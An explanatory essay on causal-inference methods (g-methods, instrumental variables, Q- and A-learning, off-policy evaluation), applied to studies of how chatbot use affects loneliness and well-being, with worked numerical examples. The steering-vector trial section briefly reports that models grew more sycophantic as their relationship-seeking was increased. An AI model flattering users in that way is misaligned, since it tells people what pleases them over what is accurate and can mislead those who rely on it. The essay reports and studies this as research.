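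Psychologists have already used marginal structural models to study variables that may affect each other. Prati (2025), in *The Relationship Between Global and Domain‐Specific Evaluations of Life Satisfaction*, applied them to 25,181 people in a Swiss panel to test whether satisfaction with areas like work and health affects overall life satisfaction, or the reverse. Prati fitted separate models for each direction and found links in both. Two of the study's methods would suit chatbot research. Prati measured time-varying confounders a year before the exposure, which avoids overlapping periods, and checked that the weights had nearly removed the correlation between confounders and exposure.

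Small samples can produce effect estimates so large that they are hard to take at face value. Klungsøyr, Antonsen and Wilberg (2017), in *Contours of a causal feedback mechanism between adaptive personality and psychosocial function*, studied 113 patients with personality disorders over six years. They estimated that improving patients' capacity for relationships by one standard deviation at two successive assessments would improve their functioning by 3.5 standard deviations (2.0 to 4.96). That is roughly 17 points on a 100-point scale, more than the 14 points the average patient gained over the whole study.

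Weighting also lacks the main advantage of a random intercept, because it adjusts only for what researchers recorded. Adjusting for earlier loneliness scores can partly account for unrecorded stable differences. In the example where neither variable affected the other, adjusting for two earlier scores instead of one would cut the false coefficient from 0.16 to 0.11. A researcher with four surveys could reasonably run both analyses, but agreement between them wouldn't rule out confounding by money worries that nobody had asked about.

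## Randomised trials in which people still choose how much to chat

Random assignment spreads people with money worries roughly evenly between groups, even if nobody asked about those worries. But chatbot trials often assign only the kind of chatbot or conversation and let people decide how long to talk.

In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned people a chatbot and a type of conversation. Neither made a significant difference to their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so this result does not prove that heavy use does harm.

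### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes with three types of conversation. The modes were text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, and an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. Some people could talk about anything, some got a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for), and some got an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

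The researchers asked people to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and let them use their accounts as they liked beyond that. In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report that the team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Most of those who completed it aimed for roughly the minimum, while a few went far beyond it. Average use per person ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day.

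| Assigned condition | Average minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 |
| Open-ended conversation | 6.02 |
| Personal conversation | 5.12 |
| Non-personal conversation | 4.92 |

Suppose Ruth had joined this trial and lost her job in the second week. She would probably have chatted more and ended the month lonelier in any of the nine conditions. The trial would have randomly assigned whether she typed or talked, but not how long she chatted, which would have depended on what was happening in her life.

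Phang and colleagues found that people's well-being at the start could heavily influence both how much they used the chatbot and how they felt at the end. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that adjustment can't account for later events, such as a job loss in week two. An average over the whole month also can't show whether chatbot use or loneliness rose first.

People in the trial reported their mood after each day's required conversation and answered a longer questionnaire every week. With these data, researchers could use a g-method to relate each week's minutes to what people had reported before that week. The analysis would still need sequential exchangeability, but it would adjust for changes in mood during the month.

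The trial also can't show whether chatting is better than not chatting, because every group had a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain this.

### Adjusting for what happened after assignment

The trial's first report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025), found that people assigned to either voice were significantly less lonely than people assigned to text, with coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. Voice users were also less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent. The later version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

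The regressions in the first version adjusted for how many minutes a day people used the chatbot. Voice users chatted for longer partly because the researchers had given them a chatbot with a voice, so usage was partly a result of the treatment.

Adjusting for usage removes any effect of voice that works through longer chats. In a linear regression, the unadjusted difference between voice and text equals the adjusted difference plus the product of the extra minutes voice produced and the coefficient for minutes. Voice produced more minutes, and more minutes were associated with more loneliness, so leaving usage out of the regression would make the apparent benefit of voice smaller.

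The adjustment can also create a difference where there is none, because usage is a collider. In an invented trial, 1,000 people get text and 1,000 get voice. Half of each group has a bad month, which raises final loneliness from 2 to 3 on a four-point scale. Neither voice nor chatting affects loneliness. With text, 60% of the people having a bad month chat for a long time, compared with 20% of the others. Voice is more fun, so these figures rise to 80% and 50%.

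| Length of chats | Text: people | Text: bad month | Text: average loneliness | Voice: people | Voice: bad month | Voice: average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 400 | 300 | 2.75 | 650 | 400 | 2.62 |
| Short | 600 | 200 | 2.33 | 350 | 100 | 2.29 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | 2.50 | 1,000 | 500 | 2.50 |

The bottom row correctly shows that voice makes no difference to loneliness. But among people with long chats, voice users look less lonely, because voice also keeps contented people talking. Among people with short chats, voice users look slightly less lonely too, because few people having a bad month keep their voice chats short. A regression that adjusted for chat length would make voice appear to lower loneliness by about 0.09 points.

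People with long chats are also lonelier than people with short ones, by 0.42 points in the text group and 0.33 in the voice group, although chatting had no effect on their loneliness. So a trial in which nothing affects loneliness can produce the main results of both versions of the paper. The link between usage and loneliness is weak evidence about whether chatbots affect loneliness, though they may still do so.

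The later abstract doesn't explain why the results changed. The researchers tested four outcomes against several conditions, so a few significant results could have been flukes. But some of the original p-values were below 0.001 and would have survived a correction for the number of tests, so the researchers presumably changed their models in some other way. Dropping usage from the models would have shifted the loneliness results in the observed direction.

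A smaller problem of the same kind affects dependence and problematic use. Their "initial" values were measured at the end of the first week, when people had already been using their assigned chatbot for several days. If the engaging voice made people dependent within that week and their dependence then stayed level, adjusting for those values would hide the effect.

### Trials that set the amount of chatting

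Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling usage more tightly. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants took time-stamped screenshots when they started and stopped, and a researcher checked the screenshots. Participants earned a bonus if they did the task at least five days a week and could be removed from the study if they did it on fewer than four.

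The 155 people who finished the study did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week in both groups. Bad days could therefore rarely have stopped people from chatting, though they could still have led people to chat for longer than ten minutes.

Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, in social health (a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with social life) or in how people thought the task had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. With groups of 78 and 77 people, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. It would usually miss an effect as small as the 0.10 that Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness when people gave up AI assistants.

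The paper puts more weight on the finding that people who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a mechanism by which chatbots affect relationships. But they didn't randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Someone who enjoys Replika may credit it with feelings and also say that it has helped, without one belief causing the other. People who saw it as more humanlike did not score significantly differently on the social health scale.

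A trial's result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Comparing the chatbot only with the journal would have shown no effect, but would not have revealed that texting a stranger worked better.

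### Randomising how strongly a model seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the behaviour of the model itself. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it writes, to push its replies towards some trait. Kirk and colleagues trained one on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Relationship-seeking replies used humour, expressed emotions and showed interest in the user as a friend might.

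The researchers set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number, $\lambda$. They used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A dose of 0 leaves the model (Llama-3.1-70B) unchanged, and negative doses make it colder and more formal.

Written instructions could also make a model warmer, but users can override those instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. A sad user might well ask for more warmth, and a model that became warmer in response would bring treatment-confounder feedback into the trial.

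The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, with about 400 at each dose. Participants had a 5- to 10-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started the conversations reached the end, and dropout did not differ between the groups. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

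People rated the model most engaging and likeable at a moderately positive dose of relationship-seeking, and their ratings fell at the highest dose. Attachment also peaked at a moderate dose. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as theirs at a dose of 0.28, so many people already use models not far from the peak. A trial that compared only the least and most relationship-seeking models would have missed this pattern.

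The appeal of the relationship-seeking models also faded. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding models on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking models and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings from a single conversation would therefore overstate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking model a month later.

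Each week, people also rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Those with relationship-seeking models scored about 6 points higher on average. Distress rose in all the groups, but faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect a reaction to the study ending. We can't tell from the trial whether people who kept their chatbot would have become steadily more attached.

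After four weeks, emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was the same with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects. Social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). Relationship-seeking models left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

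People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). To check whether the emotional conversations did harm, the researchers compared both groups with people who had only one session. The policy group did better than the one-session group, and the emotional group did about the same. This suggests that the emotional group missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomise people between the two trials.

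The model also became much more sycophantic as the dose of warmth rose, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

Kirk and colleagues also answered a different question from Fang and colleagues. In the steering trial, a warm model couldn't keep people chatting late into the night, because every conversation was part of a fixed schedule. The trial therefore estimates the effect of warmth when people chat for only a few minutes each weekday. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the comparison between conditions includes any harm or benefit from the extra chatting that a condition produces. A developer choosing a chatbot's personality needs to know about that extra chatting, but the fixed schedule is better for finding out whether warm replies are harmful in themselves.

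### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol effects

Besides the intention-to-treat effect of the assignment itself, researchers can estimate a per-protocol effect, which is the effect of following the assigned plan throughout. If $Z$ is the assignment and $\bar a$ is a whole history of usage, the two effects are, in that order,

$$E[Y^{z=1}] - E[Y^{z=0}] \quad\text{and}\quad E[Y^{\bar a=\bar 1}] - E[Y^{\bar a=\bar 0}]$$

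*Designing target trials using electronic health records* explains that the effect of being assigned a treatment equals the effect of following the assignment for a treatment such as a single vaccine dose given in a clinic, because everyone gets what the researchers assigned. The two effects can differ when people have to take a pill every day for three months, or talk to a chatbot every day for four weeks.

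*Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects* points out that a trial has one intention-to-treat effect but as many per-protocol effects as there are ways to define a departure from the protocol. For example, a protocol of "at least five minutes a day" allows someone to chat for fifty. If researchers want the effect of exactly five minutes, they have to count heavy users as departing from the protocol, just like people who skipped days.

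Estimating a per-protocol effect by dropping everyone who didn't follow the plan undoes the randomisation. Suppose researchers assign 500 people to chat every night for four weeks and 500 not to chat, and that chatting has no effect. After two weeks, 200 people in each group are in low mood. They will score 16 on a depression questionnaire at the end, and the others will score 8. Half of the people in low mood in the chat group stop chatting, while everyone else follows the plan. The 400 people left in the chat group average 10 points, compared with 11.2 in the other group, so chatting appears to lower scores by 1.2 points.

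Inverse probability weighting corrects this by counting twice each of the 100 people who kept chatting in low mood, which brings the average back to 11.2. Comparing people with the same mood at two weeks would also work here. But if chatting did affect mood in the first two weeks, that comparison would remove part of its effect, as it did in the worked example. Estimating per-protocol effects therefore requires g-methods and the assumption of sequential exchangeability.

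Correcting for treatment switching can change a trial's estimate substantially. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* (Al Tawil, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a trial of two lung cancer drugs, brigatinib and crizotinib. Of the 138 patients assigned to crizotinib, 65 switched to brigatinib after their cancer progressed. The trial's intention-to-treat analysis gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.81 in favour of brigatinib (0.53 to 1.22), and an analysis that corrected for switching gave 0.50 (0.28 to 0.87). When Al Tawil and colleagues varied the models, weighting gave cumulative hazard ratios from 0.38 to 0.73, while the g-formula gave 0.61 to 0.72. All the corrected estimates suggest that switching hid some of brigatinib's benefit, but they vary in how much. Chatbot researchers also have far less information about why people keep chatting than cancer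 doctors record about why patients change drugs.

### Using random assignment as an instrument

Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of usage without knowing why people chat. An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that changes the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* gives random assignment in a trial as an ideal example. If $A$ is minutes of chatting a day, the simplest estimate is

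$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z=1]-E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[A \mid Z=1]-E[A \mid Z=0]}$$

The numerator is the intention-to-treat effect on the outcome, and the denominator is the effect of assignment on usage. If one group chats for 10 minutes a day more because of its assignment and ends up 0.2 points lonelier, each extra daily minute adds about 0.02 points. Ruth's job loss doesn't bias this estimate, even if nobody recorded it, because people who lost their jobs are equally common in both groups. Researchers often use two-stage least squares, which first predicts each person's usage from the assignment and then relates the outcome to the predicted usage.

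An instrument has to meet three conditions, which *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* calls relevance, independence and the exclusion restriction. *Instrumental variables for implementation science* adds monotonicity, which researchers need to interpret the result as an average effect for the people whose behaviour the instrument changed. The table applies all four to the engaging voice and text groups in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

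| Condition | Meaning | Engaging voice compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Assignment changes usage | Holds: 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 |
| Independence | Assignment and outcome share no causes | Holds at assignment, but dropout could upset it among the 981 who finished |
| Exclusion restriction | Assignment affects the outcome only through usage | Fails if talking to an expressive voice affects loneliness in itself |
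| Monotonicity | Assignment to voice makes nobody chat less | Doubtful: someone with flatmates may happily type but hate talking aloud |

The exclusion restriction is the most serious problem. The engaging voice changed the quality of conversations as well as their length, but the formula attributes the whole difference in loneliness to length. If each extra daily minute raises loneliness by 0.03 points, the 1.81 minutes added by the engaging voice would raise it by about 0.054 points. If the voice is also comforting and lowers loneliness by the same amount, the groups end up equally lonely and the formula gives an effect of zero for extra chatting. If the comfort lowers loneliness by 0.10 points, the formula gives a decrease of 0.025 points per extra minute, when the true effect is an increase of 0.03.

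The conversation types have the same fault. People who could choose the topic chatted for about a minute a day longer, but they also talked about different things. In the steering trial, the dose changed the model's behaviour by design, so it would be a poor instrument for usage even if people had chosen their own hours.

A better instrument would change the amount of chatting without changing the chatbot. Researchers could give everyone the same model and randomly limit half of them to ten minutes a day. Longer chats might still turn to more personal topics, but that wouldn't violate the exclusion restriction, because the change of topic would be a result of the extra time. The limit could violate it if being cut off mid-sentence annoyed people, however long they had chatted.

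The result would also apply only to people whose usage the limit changed. Someone who already chats for only five minutes a day would contribute nothing to the estimate. That is an advantage here, because the people who run into the limit are the heavy users, and most of the worry is about them. But one random assignment for the whole month can't separate the effects of chatting in week one from those of chatting in week four. To do that, researchers would have to randomise the limit again each week, or go back to g-methods and their assumption about what was recorded.

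## From dynamic treatment regimes to reinforcement learning

If researchers randomised a usage limit each week, they could learn whether it helps on average, and also who should get it and when. A limit might help people who feel fine but harm those who feel low, in which case the best advice would depend on each person's mood that week.

A dynamic treatment regime is a rule that sets each treatment decision from the person's history so far. Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, describes one from Fast Track, a programme to prevent behavioural problems in children. Each semester, a counsellor scored how well a family was functioning. Families who scored 8 or less got 16 home visits the next semester, those who scored 9 to 16 got 8, and the rest got 4. The programme's team worried that too many visits might make families dependent on the help, but had very little guidance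 on how to design the rule.

Murphy's paper proposed a way to estimate the best rule from data. A year later, Robins's *Optimal Structural Nested Models for Optimal Sequential Decisions* (2004) approached the same problem by extending the models behind g-estimation. Both methods aim to estimate the rule that would give the best average outcome if everyone followed it.

### Q-learning on the two-week example

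The best choice this week depends on what the person will do next week, so it helps to start with the last decision and work backwards. Q-learning does this with a function $Q$, for "quality", which gives the expected outcome of each option if the person makes the best choices afterwards. On the depression questionnaire in the worked example, lower scores are better, so the best option is the one with the lowest $Q$:

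$$Q_2(a_1,l,a_2)=E[Y\mid A_1=a_1,L=l,A_2=a_2]$$

$$V_2(a_1,l)=\min_{a_2}Q_2(a_1,l,a_2)$$

$$Q_1(a_1)=E[V_2(a_1,L)\mid A_1=a_1]$$

In week 2, heavy use is best in both moods, so the values $V_2$ are 15 for people in low mood and 7 for everyone else. The researcher then averages these values over the moods that each week 1 choice produces:

$$Q_1(1)=0.4\times15+0.6\times7=10.2$$

$$Q_1(0)=0.6\times15+0.4\times7=11.8$$

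Heavy use is also best in week 1. The figure for light use is 11.8, rather than the 12.8 in the worked example, because Q-learning assumes that people who start with light use will switch to heavy use in week 2.

In this case the best rule gives everyone the same advice. Suppose instead that heavy use in week 2 still lowers the score by 1 point for people in low mood, but raises it by 1 point for everyone else. Then the best rule depends on mood, and it beats every fixed plan:

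| Plan | Average score |
|---|---|
| Light use in both weeks | 12.8 |
| Light use, then heavy use | 12.6 |
| Heavy use in both weeks | 11.4 |
| Heavy use, then light use | 11.2 |
| Heavy use, then heavy use only if in low mood | 10.8 |

The rule also covers people who made a poor choice in week 1. Someone who used the chatbot lightly that week and was in low mood at the end of the week should still use the chatbot heavily in week 2.

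With real data, researchers fit a regression for each $Q$, and the regressions for earlier decisions are hard to get right. Wang and Tom (2025) explain in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* that even if a linear model is correct for the last decision, picking the best option puts a kink in the relationship. The correct model for the previous decision is then a complicated curve, which a standard linear regression will fit poorly.

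### Regrets and blips

Murphy's method models regrets. The regret of an option is how much worse the expected outcome is under that option than under the best one, assuming the best choices afterwards. Robins's method models blips, which compare an option with a fixed reference option, such as light use. Murphy's paper treats high outcomes as good, so for a depression score the signs flip:

$$\text{regret: }\;\mu_t(h,a)=Q_t(h,a)-\min_{a'}Q_t(h,a')$$

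$$\text{blip: }\;\gamma_t(h,a)=Q_t(h,a)-Q_t(h,0)$$

Here $h$ is the person's history before decision $t$, and 0 is the reference option. In the original example, light use has a regret of 1.6 points in week 1 and 1 point in week 2. Heavy use has blips of −1.6 and −1 in those weeks.

Blips and regrets can each be calculated from the other. The regret of an option is its blip minus the lowest blip available to someone with that history. In *Demystifying Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Moodie, Richardson and Stephens (2007) show that Murphy's model is a special case of Robins's, although Murphy and Robins estimate their models differently.

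These blips differ slightly from those in the worked example, which assumed light use after the decision. In the original data, both kinds of blip are the same because heavy use in week 2 helps everyone equally. In the version where it helps only people in low mood, the week 1 blip is −1.6 if light use follows and −1.4 if the best choice follows. Starting with heavy use is worth less when the best choice follows because people who end week 1 in low mood can then benefit from heavy use in week 2.

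Murphy's paper shows that researchers can also use regrets to estimate the average outcome under the best rule, by subtracting the average regret per person from the average outcome in the data. The 1,000 people in the original example average 11.5 points. In week 1, 500 of them used the chatbot lightly, with a regret of 1.6 points each, and in week 2, 500 used it lightly, with a regret of 1 point each. These regrets total 1,300 points, or 1.3 per person, so the estimated average under the best rule is 11.5 − 1.3 = 10.2.

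Murphy tested the method on simulated data about children who might need special education or tutoring, with ten rounds of decisions. The best possible average outcome was 30. The estimated rules averaged 29.27, while giving every child the same amount of tutoring averaged 15.98. When Murphy modeled the regrets with the wrong shape, the estimated rules averaged 28.22.

But Murphy's method also needs a correct model of who gets treated. Moodie and colleagues simulated patients with HIV for whom the best rule was to start zidovudine immediately if their CD4 count was below 250, or six months later if it was then below 360. In one version, doctors were more likely to treat patients with low counts, but the analyst wrongly assumed they assigned the drug at random. The average estimates from Murphy's method then implied that nobody should start immediately.

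A doubly robust form of g-estimation still found the right rule if its outcome model was correct. When that model was wrong as well, the estimated cut-offs were 226 and 325, which are close to the true values.

### A-learning

To choose between two options, a researcher only needs to know which is better. Any $Q$ for two options splits into a part that doesn't depend on the choice and a contrast between the options:

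$$Q_t(h,a)=m_t(h)+a\,C_t(h)$$

The first part, $m_t(h)$, describes how people with each history would do under light use. It may be very complicated because it covers everything else that affects mood. The contrast $C_t(h)$ is the blip of heavy use. Advantage learning, or A-learning, requires a correct model of the contrast and a model of who chooses which option, but it doesn't require a correct model of $m_t(h)$. With two options, one common version of A-learning is g-estimation, assuming the best choices are made afterwards.

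In the original example, the formula from the worked example gives a week 2 contrast of −1. The researcher subtracts 1 point from the score of everyone who used the chatbot lightly that week to get the score they would have had with the best choice. The adjusted scores average 10.2 among people who started with heavy use and 11.8 among the rest, as in Q-learning.

*Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) compared the two methods on simulated data with 200 patients and one decision. When all the models were correct, Q-learning estimated one part of the contrast much more precisely than A-learning did. The decisions were still about equally good, with the Q-learning rule achieving 97% of the best possible average outcome and the A-learning rule 95%. When the model of the outcome was badly wrong, the Q-learning rule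 did about 10% worse than the A-learning rule.

A-learning therefore seems safer when researchers know more about how people decide whether to use a chatbot than about what determines their mood. They may not know much about either.

Moodie and colleagues also applied g-estimation and Murphy's method to men in the cohort behind the zidovudine study. Neither method detected an effect of starting the drug on CD4 counts at 12 months. In an ordinary regression, men who started between 6 and 12 months had counts 74 cells lower (95% interval 44 to 104), probably because men with low counts were more likely to start. Only 308 men started the drug during the year, so the two better methods could easily have missed a benefit as small as the 30 cells in the Concorde trial. Nobody stopped the drug during that year, so neither method could evaluate a rule for stopping it.

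### A translation table

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for most of these ideas. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) matches several of the terms across the two fields and warns that using the same mathematics doesn't supply the causal assumptions.

| Epidemiology | Reinforcement learning | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| History | State | A state is often a summary of the history |
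| Dynamic treatment regime | Policy | Regimes usually pick one option, while policies often choose at random |
| Propensity | Logging probability | Researchers usually estimate the first, but an operator can record the second |
| Final outcome | Return | A return adds up rewards from many steps |
| G-formula | Policy value | The g-formula is a way to calculate the value, and needs causal assumptions |
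| Inverse probability weighting | Importance sampling | A marginal structural model also fits a model across plans |
| Blip | Advantage | A blip uses a reference option, and an advantage uses the policy's average |
| Positivity | Coverage | Very close |

The logging policy is the system or rule that determined the actions in the data. It is the model that generated the replies if the actions are a chatbot's replies, or the users' own behaviour if the action is how much to chat.

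A blip is easy to confuse with an advantage, which compares an action with the average outcome under people's current behaviour. In the original example, people in low mood have an 80% chance of heavy use in week 2, so they average 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 16 = 15.2 points, and the advantage of heavy use is 15 − 15.2 = −0.2. People who are not in low mood have a 20% chance of heavy use and average 7.8 points, so for them the advantage is −0.8. The blip is −1 for both groups, which means heavy use helps them equally. The advantage is closer to zero for people in low mood because most of them are already heavy users. Someone who mistook advantages for treatment effects would wrongly conclude that heavy use helps people who are not in low mood four times as much.

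Importance sampling estimates the value of one policy at a time. A marginal structural model uses similar weights but fits an equation that covers many plans at once. Twenty weeks of heavy or light use allow more than a million plans, and hardly anyone will have followed any particular one. The model might assume that only the number of heavy weeks matters, so that people who followed different plans can all contribute to the estimate. The estimate will be wrong if the order of the weeks also matters.

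### Estimating the value of a policy from old data

A developer may want to know how well a new policy would work before anyone uses it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from data that another policy produced. Let $b(a\mid h)$ be the probability that the logging policy chose option $a$ for someone with history $h$, and let $\pi(a\mid h)$ be the same probability under the new policy. The importance sampling estimate for $n$ people and $T$ decisions is

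$$\hat V_{IS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{i,T}\,Y_i,\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(A_{ik}\mid H_{ik})}{b(A_{ik}\mid H_{ik})}$$

$Y_i$ is the final outcome of person $i$. The weight $\rho_{i,T}$ measures how much more or less likely that person's choices would have been under the new policy. If any of those choices has zero probability under the new policy, the weight is zero.

For heavy use in both weeks of the original example, these weights are twice the earlier ones (2.5 and 10) because they include the 50% chance of each person's week 1 choice. The estimate is again 10.2.

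This estimate ignores the 780 people who did something else. A doubly robust estimate also uses their data, through a model $\hat Q$ of the expected outcome under the new policy:

$$\hat V_{DR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\{\hat V_1(H_{i1})+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_{i,t}\left[\hat V_{t+1}(H_{i,t+1})-\hat Q_t(H_{it},A_{it})\right]\right\}$$

Here $\hat V_t(h)$ is the average of $\hat Q_t(h,a)$ over the options that the new policy would choose, and $\hat V_{T+1}$ is the recorded outcome $Y_i$. The first term is the model's prediction at the start. The square brackets contain the model's error at each step, which is the difference between its predictions before and after the step, with the recorded outcome replacing the later prediction at the last step. The weights make these errors representative of people following the new policy, so adding the weighted errors corrects the first prediction.

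The table shows the results when the inputs are wrong. The bad outcome model predicts 12 points for everyone, whatever they do. The bad logging probabilities give everyone a 50% chance of heavy use in week 2.

| Estimate | Correct logging probabilities | Bad logging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 10.2 | 11.28 |
| Doubly robust, correct outcome model | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Doubly robust, bad outcome model | 10.2 | 12.72 |

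One correct input is enough for the doubly robust estimate, but with two bad inputs it does worse here than importance sampling.

Double machine learning offers similar protection when estimating blips. For each decision, one machine learning model predicts the outcome from the history, and another predicts the treatment. The researcher subtracts each prediction from the recorded value. The estimated blip is the average product of the two remainders, divided by the average squared remainder for treatment. The researcher subtracts the estimated effect of that decision from the outcomes, then repeats the process for the previous decision. Researchers usually train the prediction models on one part of the data and calculate the remainders on another, so that overfitting doesn't distort the result. Rawat's survey covers a version for the structural nested models used in g-estimation.

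In week 2 of the original example, perfect predictions give a blip of −1. If the models predict scores half a point too high and the chance of heavy use 5 percentage points too high, the estimate is −0.83. Halving both prediction errors gives −0.96. This reduces the error in the estimate to about a quarter of its previous size, because the two prediction errors multiply. The estimate can therefore be fairly accurate even with rough predictions of mood and usage, provided that neither is very bad.

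Wang and Tom complain that machine learning in this field tends to produce decision rules too complicated to interpret. Double machine learning also addresses this problem, because the predictions can be as complicated as necessary while the blip, and so the rule, stays simple.

### The cost of long horizons

Importance sampling becomes much harder as the number of decisions grows. Suppose an app chooses between two kinds of reply at random, with equal chances, and its developer wants to evaluate a fixed rule that picks one reply at each step. Half the users match the rule at the first step, and a quarter match it at the first two. After 10 steps, 1 history in 1,024 matches, and after 20 steps, 1 in 1,048,576 does.

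Twenty steps, or replies, might make up a single evening's conversation. With data on a million users, the developer would expect about one match after 20 steps and would have a 39% chance of no match. If one user matched and scored 20 on a depression questionnaire, the estimate would be about 21. If nobody matched, the estimate would be 0, which would make it look as if depression had been cured.

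A doubly robust estimate would be more sensible, because its outcome model would still make a prediction when nobody matched. But the developer would then rely almost entirely on that model for the later steps.

Reinforcement learning often deals with long horizons by assuming a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If tomorrow's mood depends only on today's mood and today's chatting, then every day from every user is a separate example, and the analysis doesn't need users who followed a rule for 20 days in a row. This assumption is doubtful for mood. Two people may feel equally low today, one after a bad night and the other after a bad year, and their moods tomorrow will probably differ.

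Methods like Q-learning that work backwards from a last decision also can't extrapolate beyond the period the data cover, as Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) point out in lecture slides. They suggest that this might be acceptable for diseases such as cancer, then describe methods with no fixed end, including one applied to type 1 diabetes. People may use a chatbot for years, so chatbot use is more like diabetes in this respect.

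### Smaller changes in policy

Developers and researchers can also ask about policies closer to what people already do. In *Causal Effect Models for Realistic Individualized Treatment and Intention to Treat Rules*, van der Laan and Petersen study "realistic" rules, which assign an option only to people who could have had it. The earlier plan of heavy use except during a crisis is one example.

In 2019 the statistician Edward Kennedy proposed an even gentler change, which multiplies everyone's odds of treatment by some number $\delta$. If someone has probability $p$ of heavy use, the new probability is

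$$\frac{\delta p}{1-p+\delta p}$$

With $\delta=2$, a probability of 20% becomes 33%, and 80% becomes 89%. A probability of zero stays at zero, so positivity is no longer necessary. Someone who used the chatbot heavily despite a 2% chance of doing so would get a weight of 1.96 for that decision, compared with 50 under a rule that required heavy use.

Doubling the odds of heavy use in both weeks of the original example would lower the average score from 11.5 to 11.14. This 0.36-point drop is much smaller than the 2.6-point difference between always and never using the chatbot heavily, but it may be closer to what a developer could achieve with a reminder or a redesigned home screen.

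Small shifts also help with long horizons, although the weights still multiply. Suppose people have a 50% chance of heavy use in each of 20 weeks. Doubling the odds every week would leave an effective sample size of about 12% of the original, while raising them by a tenth would leave about 96%. But estimates for small shifts are little help in predicting the effects of large ones, since several hours of chatting a day might do harm even if a little extra does not.

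### What guided the action

Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume that the recorded state contains everything that both guided the action and affects the outcome. Epidemiologists call this assumption sequential exchangeability and spend much of their time worrying about whether it holds. Rawat attributes the difference to where the data come from. Reinforcement learning developed around games and simulators, where researchers control the whole process and can generate millions of new examples, a situation Rawat calls "simulator omnipotence". Economists, like epidemiologists, mostly work with records of choices that people made for their own reasons.

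When a program chooses actions using only recorded information, the assumption is true by design. Schulte and colleagues note that it is also true in a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), which randomises each person again at every decision.

Murphy suggests that "no unmeasured direct confounders" would be a better name for the assumption than the usual "no unmeasured confounders". The assumption allows unrecorded events, such as Ruth's job loss, to affect treatment, but only through what the researcher recorded. Direct effects are much easier to rule out for a chatbot's replies than for usage, because the operator can save the inputs to the replies.

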